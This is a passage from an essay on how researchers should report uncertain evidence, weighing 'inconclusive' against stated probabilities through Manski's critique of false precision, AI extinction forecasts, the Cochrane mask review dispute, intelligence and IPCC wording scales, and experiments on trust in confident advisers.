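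An example shows why it can matter. Two authors both think there is a 60% chance that the next school programme to face a large trial will succeed. One has seen three such trials, of which two succeeded. The other has seen 498, of which 299 succeeded. Both began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Statisticians would describe what they now believe about the success rate as Beta(3,2) and Beta(300,200). The first number in each pair is the count of successes plus one, and the second is the count of failures plus one. The credence that the next programme will succeed is the first number divided by the total:

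3 / (3 + 2) = 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%.

Then the next programme fails, and each author adds one to the count of failures:

3 / (3 + 3) = 50%, and 300 / (300 + 201) = 59.9%.

The author with little evidence drops ten points, while the other barely moves. If both had printed "60%", readers couldn't have told them apart.

The difference doesn't affect a single bet on the next trial, because both authors should accept the same odds and both expect a Brier score of 0.24. It does matter to an education ministry that would fund such programmes only if more than half of them worked. Under Beta(3,2), there is a 31% chance that the true success rate is below half, so another trial could well change the decision. Under Beta(300,200), the chance is a few in a million, and another trial would be a waste of money. The ministry can't tell these cases apart from "60%" alone, so an author who calls the evidence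 inconclusive warns the ministry that it may want more before it decides.

But the word "inconclusive" can also hide how much evidence there is. An author who has seen one success and one failure puts the chance of success at 50%, and so does one who has seen 249 of each. Both could fairly call the evidence inconclusive, in the first case because it is thin and in the second because it is mixed. One more failure would lower the first author's estimate to 40% and the second's to 49.9%, so the ministry would learn a lot from another trial in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

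### Manski's case against false precision

The economist Charles Manski has campaigned for years against researchers sounding surer than their evidence allows. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) criticises the common habit of reporting exact predictions and estimates without saying how uncertain they are. He uses "incredible certitude" to mean certainty that isn't believable.

One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how bills would affect the American federal budget. In a draft of the same article, Manski (2018) describes its 2017 prediction that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said its estimates were uncertain but gave no range. According to Manski, the media mostly take these figures at face value. This is close to a claim that readers over-trust researchers' predictions,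 though he bases it on watching the news rather than on an experiment. He suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure.

Manski rejects a popular excuse for exact predictions, that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds the psychological evidence for it weak, since people vary widely in how they handle uncertainty. He thinks exact predictions persist because scientists reward strong, novel findings and an impatient public rewards simple answers.

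In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He recommends that researchers start with assumptions nearly everyone would accept and see what they can conclude from them, which is often a range rather than a single figure.

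Missing data provide a simple example. Suppose that 80% of the pupils offered free breakfasts sat the end-of-year test and 60% of those improved, which is 48% of all the pupils offered breakfasts. Anywhere from none to all of the absent 20% might also have improved, so the true share lies between 48% and 68%. Adding more schools won't narrow this range if a fifth of the pupils are always absent. A researcher can get a single figure of 60% by assuming that absent pupils did as well as the others, but pupils who miss tests may well be different.

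A printed credence of 70% expresses doubt, so it isn't incredible certitude. But Manski's principle counts against it if the author can't defend the assumptions that lead to 70% rather than 55%. The principle counts just as much against stopping at "inconclusive", since a range of 48% to 68% rules out most possible answers. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) complains that a 2025 report by the American National Academies used "uncertain" almost entirely as a yes-or-no label. It called the effectiveness of climate adaptation measures uncertain, for instance, without indicating how uncertain. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski made a similar complaint that experts acknowledged many uncertainties about the pandemic but measured few of them well.

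He therefore only partly agrees with authors who write "inconclusive". Like them, he thinks readers take exact figures too literally, but he doesn't argue that researchers learn little from study. He wants researchers to report what they have learned as a range.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that any range for the chance that AI will cause human extinction is hard to defend because nobody agrees on how to calculate it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, a sensible reader would ask for the evidence. Yet people tend to treat a risk estimate as more valid when it includes a number, because most of the probabilities they encounter come from a grounded method.

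Narayanan and Kapoor look for a reliable way to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI and don't find one. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with the known frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

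The numbers also vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (the most accurate forecasters from past tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past accuracy can show which group to believe, partly because accuracy scores hardly penalise people who overestimate very rare events.

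Their claim about whether study improves forecasts is narrower than the argument for "inconclusive" needs. They think that nobody has special knowledge of this particular question, but they accept that trained forecasters do well in geopolitics, and they think that forecasts of AI's economic effects or its scores on specific tests can be useful. They want forecasters to explain how they reached their probabilities of extinction, not to stop publishing them, and they want governments to refuse to restrict people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to the public.

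Numbers are not always clearer than words. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, because 15% is an enormous risk of catastrophe.

Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone makes them, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are so unreliable. On this view, people can only choose whether to state their forecasts precisely or leave them vague.

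Stating numbers can also show where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. They ask how their estimates would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack is 1% likely, and the second 80%. Under the rules of probability, an event can multiply a person's estimate by at most one divided by the probability they had given the event. The attack could therefore raise the first person's estimate up to a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, but the second person's only to 12.5%. The two have found a nearer-term disagreement that events could settle. Defenders add that if progress in AI keeps surprising someone, others have a reason to doubt that person's longer-range forecasts.

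They also point to successful forecasts of events that looked unusual. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitical questions like this one.

The reply makes a good case for exchanging numbers in an argument, but it doesn't answer the objection to using them in a cost-benefit calculation. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk of catastrophe could justify drastic measures that a 0.01% risk might not, and forecasters have only their judgement to choose between the two figures.

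### The Cochrane review of masks

Authors have better data on most questions than on extinction, and the problem may be how they summarise it. In January 2023, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, released an updated review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson et al., 2023). It covered 78 randomised trials, including some that compared medical or surgical masks with no masks.

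Six trials in the community, with 13,919 participants, counted laboratory-confirmed infections with influenza or the COVID-19 virus. The pooled risk ratio was 1.01, meaning 1% more infections in the groups assigned to masks than in the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.42, so the results were compatible with anything from 28% fewer infections with masks to 42% more. For flu-like or COVID-like illness, nine trials gave a ratio of 0.95 with a much narrower interval, from 0.84 to 1.09. The abstract says that masks "probably" make "little or no difference" to either outcome. Its conclusion adds that the high risk of bias and low adherence in the trials make it hard to draw firm conclusions.

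Tom Jefferson, the lead author, was less guarded in public. Demasi interviewed him soon after the review appeared (*Lead author of new Cochrane review speaks out*, 2023) and, in an article that September, repeated his claim that there is "just no evidence" that masks "make any difference. Full stop." The article also quotes Anthony Fauci, the former chief medical adviser to the US president, who had just told CNN that there was "no doubt that masks work". Manski calls this kind of exchange "dueling certitudes".

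Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded that March. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) calls the claim that the review shows masks don't work "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had examined whether programmes to promote masks slow the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The review couldn't establish whether wearing a mask protects the wearer. According to Science-Based Medicine's *The Cochrane mask fiasco*, she also said Jefferson's remark did not accurately represent the review's findings.

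The trials measured the effect of promoting masks, which can be much smaller than the effect of wearing them. In the trial with the most weight in the pooled results on community mask promotion, 42.3% of the mask group wore masks, as did 13.3% of the comparison group. If a mask halved the wearer's risk and protected nobody else, the mask group would have 79% of the infections it would have had without masks, and the comparison group would have 93%. The risk ratio would be about 0.84, a fall of only 16%. If adherence were similar in the other trials, this result would fall well within the interval for confirmed infections and barely within the one for flu-like illness. The pooled results therefore can't rule out that masks substantially protect their wearers.

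Soares-Weiser's "inconclusive" was a better summary than Jefferson's "full stop", but the review's figures allow a more exact one. If we treat each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and use no other evidence, there is about a 25% chance that promoting masks cuts confirmed infections by at least a tenth. The chance that the effect is smaller than a tenth in either direction is about 44% for confirmed infections and 78% for flu-like illness. If "little or no difference" means an effect that small, the abstract's "probably" fits flu-like illness but not confirmed infections. These percentages also ignore bias in the trials, so they are only a starting point for a credence.

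The correction didn't end the argument. Cochrane had said it was working with the authors to revise the abstract and plain-language summary, but in June 2024 it announced that it was no longer seeking changes to either. In *The Cochrane Editors' comments*, published by Trust the Evidence, a writer who had worked on every update of the review accused the editors of trying to discredit the authors and of playing down their own mismanagement.

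### How readers take "inconclusive"

The plain-language summary said it was uncertain, based on the studies assessed, whether wearing masks helps. Soares-Weiser apologised because even this wording was open to misinterpretation. Commentators had announced that masks don't work despite the stated uncertainty, though the abstract's "little or no difference" may have misled them more than the summary did.

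Statisticians have long warned against treating inconclusive evidence as evidence of no effect. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland did so in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal* titled "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A trial that is too small will often fail to detect a real benefit, and calling it "negative" implies that it showed there was none. An article in *Scientific American* made the same complaint about the mask review and an earlier Cochrane report on dental floss, arguing that flawed studies can still be informative. A reader who takes "inconclusive" to mean "no effect" could easily end up further from the truth than one who trusts an author's 70% estimate too much.

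The phrase "no evidence" makes confusion especially likely. In an earlier interview with UnHerd, Jefferson said there was no evidence that masks make any difference, except for people exposed on the front lines, then added that "we don't know" whether they do. The two statements are consistent if "no evidence" means that no good trial has settled the matter. Without the second statement, many listeners would take the first to mean that masks are useless.

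Calling evidence "inconclusive" also hides which way the author leans. The lean matters because describing evidence takes judgement, though defenders of the word would say that it describes the evidence and that the lean is the author's own business. Absolutely Maybe, a blog that discussed the mask trials, points out that reviewers choose which studies to include and how to combine them, and then decide what the combined result means. An author who leans towards breakfasts may ask for less proof before calling the evidence conclusive than one who leans against them. Readers can't allow for that difference if neither author says which way they lean or how much proof they would want.

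Calling evidence inconclusive is hardest to defend when the reader has to act, like the head teacher who must decide about breakfasts before the trial results are available. If she reads that the evidence is inconclusive and does nothing, she has made the same decision as someone who is sure that breakfasts don't work. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains how the European Food Safety Authority handles doubtful evidence, holds that decision-makers need information about uncertainty to decide rationally.

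But she may not need a probability. Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret for people who can't credibly assign one. Suppose breakfasts cost the school the equivalent of 1 point on its test results, and the evidence shows only that they raise results by 0 to 3 points. If she offers breakfasts and they do nothing, she loses 1 point. If she doesn't offer them and they would have added 3, she misses a net gain of 2. Under the rule, she chooses the option with the smaller worst-case loss, which is to offer the breakfasts.

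The answer depends only on the two ends of the range. If the most that breakfasts could add were 1.5 points, the worst loss from not offering them would be half a point, and under the rule she would not offer them. Manski's rule doesn't require the author to state a probability, but the head teacher still needs the range, and calling the evidence "inconclusive" doesn't give her one. If the author leaves it out, she will have to guess it, probably after reading much less of the evidence.

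## The case for reporting the evidence and the author's view separately

The head teacher wants to know both what the studies found and what someone who has read them all expects. An author can tell her both if the article makes clear which is which. A reader who distrusts the author's judgement can then use the findings and ignore the bet. The Rethink Priorities team did something like this when it moved its members' probabilities to a separate, unofficial article. The approach works only if readers notice the separation and people who repeat the author's number also keep it separate from the evidence.

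### Whether publishing a claim implies believing it

In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors*, Dang and Bright argue that a published conclusion doesn't tell readers what its author believes, and shouldn't have to. If they are right, a separate statement of belief gives readers information that the conclusion doesn't. They imagine a scientist whose careful research leads her to a new hypothesis. She doesn't fully believe it, and she knows that the rest of the literature points the other way, but she advocates it in a leading journal. Later research shows that it is false. Dang and Bright think she behaved exactly as a scientist should, because her colleagues had to hear about the idea before they could test it.

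The physicist William Henry Bragg did much the same. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, against the leading theory that they were pulses in the ether. In 1908 he wrote to *Nature* of an "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. In a private letter two years later, he called his theory the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more." In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which his theory could not explain. But the conflict between his results and those of his main critic, Charles Barkla, helped physicists discover that the way they produced X-rays affected the rays' energy. Bragg had worked with high-energy X-rays, which seemed to behave like particles, while Barkla had worked with lower-energy ones, which behaved more like waves.

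Dang and Bright argue from such cases that science progresses by dividing work among people who pursue rival ideas, at most one of which can be right. Scientists who know this, and who know how often results in their field fail to replicate, have good reason to doubt their own conclusions. A rule that scientists may publish only what they believe would therefore stop all but the ignorant or arrogant from publishing. Dang and Bright suggest instead that authors should be able to say they would be justified in believing the conclusion if their only evidence were the new study and whatever earlier work their field requires them to consider. Authors can meet this standard and still think the conclusion is probably false.

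Their argument covers papers that scientists write for one another and excludes statements to policymakers, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A review of school breakfasts for head teachers is closer to an IPCC report than to Zahra's paper. They also choose not to explore whether authors could solve the problem by hedging. Zahra, for example, could claim only that her own data support the hypothesis.

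Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, prefers hedging as the solution. He thinks researchers should believe the central claims they publish, partly because this pushes them to weaken a claim until they can accept it. Someone with strong but imperfect evidence that the universe is a computer simulation can write that the evidence "strongly suggests" it, or that the chances are about 50–50, as one magazine headline did. He thinks Bragg's private letter shows that Bragg accepted this norm, and notes that Bragg also hedged some of his published claims.

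It is unknown whether researchers in general accept the norm. Buckwalter says that nobody has studied the question systematically, but finds it tempting to conclude that several fields do accept it. The *Nature Human Behaviour* questionnaire doesn't settle the question, since an author who gives a claim an 80% chance of being true could be said to believe it.

The case for stating the author's view separately doesn't depend much on whether Dang and Bright or Buckwalter is right. If Dang and Bright are right, readers can't infer an author's belief from a conclusion. If Buckwalter is right, they can infer that the author believes it but not how strongly, and a stated probability is a more exact version of the hedge he recommends. A separate statement also helps when coauthors disagree. Buckwalter advises them to weaken the central claim until everyone accepts it, which can hide the disagreement.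 Readers would see the disagreement if each author gave a probability for the agreed finding.

Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, is more sceptical about the value of knowing what authors believe. Writing about philosophy, she argues that an author's belief is at most a sign that some reason exists, and that a paper should give the reason itself. This makes sense for a philosophical argument, which readers can check on the page, but less sense for a dozen trials that the head teacher will never read. The author's estimate sums up many small judgements about those trials, and few articles have room to explain them all.

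Plakias's other objection is that telling insecure authors to hedge won't help them much, because someone who distrusts her own judgement also distrusts her judgement of how confident to be. Her example is Rayna, an insecure philosopher who publishes part of her dissertation and loses even more confidence when critics reply, although her argument is correct. Plakias also doubts that hedged claims get as much attention as bold ones. Requiring every author to state a bet could therefore favour self-assured authors over accurate ones, which is a good reason to keep bets voluntary.

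The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a simpler reason for separating the two statements. In *Normative scientific conflict is unavoidable and should be welcomed*, Gelman (2025) writes that researchers can still believe a preschool programme would have large effects while admitting that the data are too weak to show it. He objects to misrepresenting the evidence for a belief. He adds that scientists have to be advocates for their ideas, critics of those ideas and dispassionate judges of the evidence, sometimes all at once, and he sees no solution to this. Separate statements don't solve it either, but they let researchers argue for their ideas outside the summary of findings.

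### Formats already in use

The IPCC rates evidence and probability on different scales. Its authors first judge how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). From these they choose a level of confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. When they can quantify the uncertainty, they may also state a range of probability with a term such as "likely" (66% to 100%) or "unlikely" (0% to 33%). These terms express a team's judgement, which is less personal than a bet.

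Readers don't always understand the terms as the IPCC defines them. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, describe an international study in which people interpreted IPCC statements more accurately when the numbers always appeared beside the words rather than only in a separate table. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales of probability terms from evidence about how people use them. People understood these scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

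American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which links words to ranges of probability, such as "likely" to 55% to 80%. Analysts who give a level of confidence in a judgement must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood of the event, since readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". The IPCC uses a different scale, so an author who gives an event a 60% probability would write "likely" under the directive but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC.

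The search for Osama bin Laden shows why a probability may need a separate statement about the evidence. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". A president deciding whether to wait would also want to know whether another month of surveillance was likely to change the estimate much, and none of these figures shows that.

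GRADE, a system that Cochrane and many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of the evidence behind each result as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few participants. The rating determines the recommended wording. For example, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" infections when the certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate and "may reduce" them when it is low. When the certainty is very low, they write that "the evidence is very uncertain".

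The Cochrane mask review used "probably" because that is GRADE's wording for moderate evidence, which is how the reviewers had rated the evidence on community mask-wearing. Many readers must have taken this rating as a statement of probability. GRADE also has no standard place for reviewers' own bets, and its wording for very uncertain evidence doesn't show which way they lean.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a less formal approach in 2017 that he called reasoning transparency. Authors begin with a summary of their main conclusions and show which considerations matter most to them. They also say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, which might be a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim, a conversation with an expert or just a hunch. This suits a single author with an opinion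 better than the institutional formats do. Under it, the breakfast article could end like this:

> A dozen small studies do not settle whether free school breakfasts raise test scores. Some found a gain, some found none, and most had too few pupils to tell. I think there is a 70% chance that the large trial due in two years will find a gain. I read every study in full, but I relied on my own judgement about which ones were well run. If another small study found no gain, I would lower my estimate to about 60%.

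The last sentence gives readers an idea of the weight of evidence by stating how far one more study would shift the author's view. An intelligence analyst could convey some of this more briefly: "The trial will likely find a gain. We have low confidence in this judgement because most existing studies are small."

### Tests of the two parts

The case for separate statements depends on readers accepting a frank account of the evidence. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested messages rewritten to follow five rules: inform rather than persuade, give a balanced account of benefits and harms, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

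In their first experiment, in April 2021, British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read a text about the vaccines. For 977 of them it was a shortened version of the National Health Service's web page, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another 982 read a balanced version that presented vaccination as a choice. It gave results from a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects and a range for how well the vaccines worked, and said nobody knew how long immunity would last. In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read either a persuasive or a balanced text about building a nuclear power plant. Participants rated how trustworthy the information and its unnamed producers were, from 1 to 7:

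| Average rating | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines: producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power: information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could easily be due to chance, but those for nuclear power were statistically significant. On both topics, people who already had a negative view trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. Only the people most in favour of vaccines beforehand, about 14% of the vaccine sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

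In the nuclear experiment, people who read the persuasive text trusted it less but supported the plant more than people who read the balanced text. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it.

The balanced texts correspond to the first half of the breakfast ending, but they didn't include the second half, where the writer openly states a view. Kerr and colleagues say that a message could in theory include all the information their rules call for and also recommend a choice, but they leave this for future studies. Their results therefore show that authors can admit uncertainty without losing much trust, but not how that trust changes if the author gives a probability such as 70% in the next paragraph.

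Officials often justify vague language by saying that precise probabilities would bias decision-makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this claim in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that readers will treat a number as settling the question.

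When respondents estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. An author who could have correctly written "likely" may write 90% when the evidence supports 70%. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. But security officials judging risky actions are very different from head teachers reading a review, and the experiments compared ways of expressing probability, not labelled opinions with unlabelled ones.

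### Whether the caveats survive

Schukraft objected that people copy the number and leave out the caveats. The closest evidence comes from health journalism, where researchers have tracked whether caveats in press releases also appear in the resulting news stories.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. In about half, they set out to include a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. One example said that an observational study of wine and cancer couldn't show that wine had caused the extra risk. Some of these releases already had such a sentence. The researchers suggested one for the other 111, and the press offices accepted 66. The team then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

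When a press release contained such a sentence, 20% of the news stories included one. When it didn't, practically none did. So journalists sometimes pass a caveat on, but they usually leave it out. This comparison wasn't randomised, because press offices decided which releases would carry the sentence. In the randomised comparison, the figures were 15% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. That test was weak because some press offices had begun adding such sentences without prompting.

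Journalists kept caution more often when it was part of the claim itself. Adams and colleagues also suggested wording such as "may increase cancer risk" for observational studies and kept "increases" for experiments. When the main claim in the press release matched the strength of the evidence, 67% of the main claims in the news did too, compared with 39% when it didn't. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a story about an experiment could match the evidence by making a strong claim. Still, they suggest that a journalist is more likely to repeat "a tentative 70%" than a warning three paragraphs later.

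The evidence doesn't show that caveats reduce news coverage, though researchers may leave them out for fear that they do. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports that only 14% of press releases making causal claims from correlational research included a caveat. Of those that did, 63% led to news stories, compared with 47% of those that didn't. For press releases that gave advice, the figures were 48% with caveats and 56% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

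Even when a caveat reaches print, readers may not see it. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* reports that press officers cared whether an article contained caveats but not necessarily where, although journalists have often said that people are unlikely to read to the end. The press officers also separated findings from opinions by using quotation marks for anything that wasn't a fact. The study questions whether the public makes that distinction, and an author who relies on a heading to mark a personal view faces the same problem. The mask dispute suggests that who makes a statement can matter more than where it appears. Jefferson gave his opinion in an interview rather than in the review, but many people took it as the review's conclusion because he was the lead author.

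These studies followed caveats about cause and effect in news stories. They didn't examine probabilities or readers' memories, so they can't show whether someone who reads the breakfast article will remember "70%" and forget the dozen small studies. But they do give authors a reason to put the main limitation in the same sentence as the number, as in "my guess, based on small studies, is 70%". This wouldn't break the intelligence directive's rule, because the sentence describes the studies without adding a level of confidence.

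An analyst can enter a range into a spreadsheet, but not a caveat, even one in the same sentence as the estimate. Davis's range for the chance that fruit flies are sentient is 5% to 50%. If a project's estimated benefit is proportional to that chance, it will be ten times larger at the top of the range than at the bottom. An analyst will find that difference hard to overlook, unless they copy only Davis's best guess.

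## Whether readers trust confident authors more

Authors may fear that admitting doubt will make readers trust them less. If readers take confidence as a sign of knowledge, an author who honestly states a 70% probability will seem less knowledgeable than a rival who states 95%, and one who says "inconclusive" may seem even less so. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to rate confident and cautious advisers, and by adding admissions of doubt to news reports and measuring how far trust falls. People tend to favour confident advisers, but much less once they can see who was right. Admitting doubt reduces trust only slightly if the author expresses it as a number.

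### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. The adviser's confidence made them think the adviser knew more, and in the third experiment it also affected how many correct calls they believed the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this inference the confidence heuristic.

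Suppose two advisers estimate the chance that each of the same ten stocks will rise, and seven of them do. One adviser gives every stock a 70% chance and the other gives every stock 95%. Both favored the correct outcome seven times, but the bolder adviser has the worse Brier score, 0.27 against 0.21. Someone who remembers only the seven successes, and how firmly each adviser predicted them, will still think the bolder adviser was better.

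Readers may also judge a forecaster by which outcome the forecast names. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, summarises eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince. Participants saw forecasts that gave an event, such as a basketball team winning a game, either a 70% or a 30% chance. They thought the forecaster who said 70% was more confident and trustworthy and had done more research, and they judged that forecast more accurate. They had focused on the team named in the forecast, although a 30% chance that Team A wins is equivalent to a 70% chance that Team B wins and gets the same Brier score whoever wins.

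An author can therefore gain some trust, without being less honest, by giving the probability of the likelier outcome. Readers will probably trust an author more for writing "there is a 70% chance that the trial will find a gain" than "there is a 30% chance that it won't". A sceptic who gives a popular claim a 30% chance of being true would do better to write that it has a 70% chance of being false.

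More recent research may explain why people like bold forecasts. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a *Management Science* study in which people making and judging predictions cared more about the chance of being exactly right than about keeping errors small. They often preferred a prediction with a better chance of being perfect, even if it also risked a larger miss. On a yes-or-no question, a 95% forecast is nearly perfect whenever the event happens. The Brier score penalizes misses much more heavily, and a single miss at 95% adds about as much to an author's total penalty as ten successes at 70%.

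Some readers react against confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People who scored badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. Price and Stone had found a hint of the opposite, that students who enjoyed thinking hard were more inclined to favour the overconfident adviser. Both results could be right, because someone can enjoy thinking and still fall for a tempting answer. An author writing for specialists may lose less trust by being cautious than one writing for the general public, but neither experiment tested that directly.

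Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied, even when this lowered their average confidence. Readers are sensible to look for this variation, since it can be a sign that an author can tell likely events from unlikely ones. But readers see the variation long before they can compare the predictions with results, so an author who varied the numbers at random might impress them just as much.

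### What changes when readers learn who was right

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied what happens when a confident person makes an obvious mistake. According to the British Psychological Society's description of the study, people considered the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

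MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by suggesting that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they have evidence of how well someone's confidence matches the facts, and then rely on that evidence instead. People seem to acquire this skill as they grow up. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six used both confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults judged people less credible for being confident when they were wrong.

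These results seem to conflict with the students' preference for the overconfident financial adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the results differed because a witness's accuracy was easier to check than an adviser's. People can easily notice a witness's one plain error, but to notice an adviser's overconfidence they have to compare a series of probabilities with a series of results.

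In the experiment, people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, named a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Participants could then revise their guesses, and accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. Half of each type were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five.

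In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs and later rated their advisers' credibility out of five. Confidence helped accurate advisers, who were rated 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if they had not, but it hurt inaccurate advisers, who were rated 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had not.

In the second study, 377 people did a similar task under one of three conditions. Some learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, some could pay to find out, and some had no way of knowing. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 75% of the way. The averages were:

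| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Available for a fee | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. People who knew nothing about their adviser's accuracy followed a confident adviser's advice almost completely, whether or not it was right.

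The information cost one prize-draw ticket per photograph, and a perfect guess could earn only two. People bought it 22% of the time, and less than half as often when the adviser was confident as when the adviser was unconfident. They therefore checked confident advisers less, even though those advisers influenced them more. A confident adviser moved people who never bought the information 83% of the way, and an unconfident one moved them 42%. Among those who bought it at least once, confidence made no difference, though they may have been warier to begin with.

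People's ratings of their advisers did not always match how closely they followed the advice. They rated confident, accurate advisers 4.41 for credibility when they could see the accuracy and 3.54 when they couldn't. But they followed the advice about equally closely in both cases, moving 84% of the way toward it in the first and 89% in the second. An author may therefore influence readers who would say they were reserving judgement.

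Readers of the school breakfast article are in much the same position as the participants who had no information. The trial's results will not be published for two years, and few readers will look up the author's earlier predictions. Until then, an author who says "95%" will probably persuade more of them than one who says "70%".

When the result arrives, readers will learn much less from it than the participants did. If a well-calibrated adviser gave 95% five times, the chance of missing all five would be about one in three million, whereas one miss at 70% is not unusual. The witnesses lost credibility after only one error, but that error was about their own movements that day, which they should have known, so readers may be more forgiving of a wrong forecast.

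Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest why people might be right to listen to confidence. A speaker who sounds sure stands to lose something if the message turns out to be unreliable, and this gives hearers a reason to believe it. The loss may be one of reputation, much like Peirce's unnamed forfeit, or something more direct. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, describe a trade-off in which a stronger commitment makes a message easier to accept but increases the speaker's loss if it proves unreliable.

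On this theory, a wager should persuade readers more than a probability alone, since the author could lose money as well as reputation. But the theory gives readers a good reason to believe a confident author only if someone will eventually find out who was right, because otherwise the author has taken no real risk.

### When "I am certain" sounds like a guess

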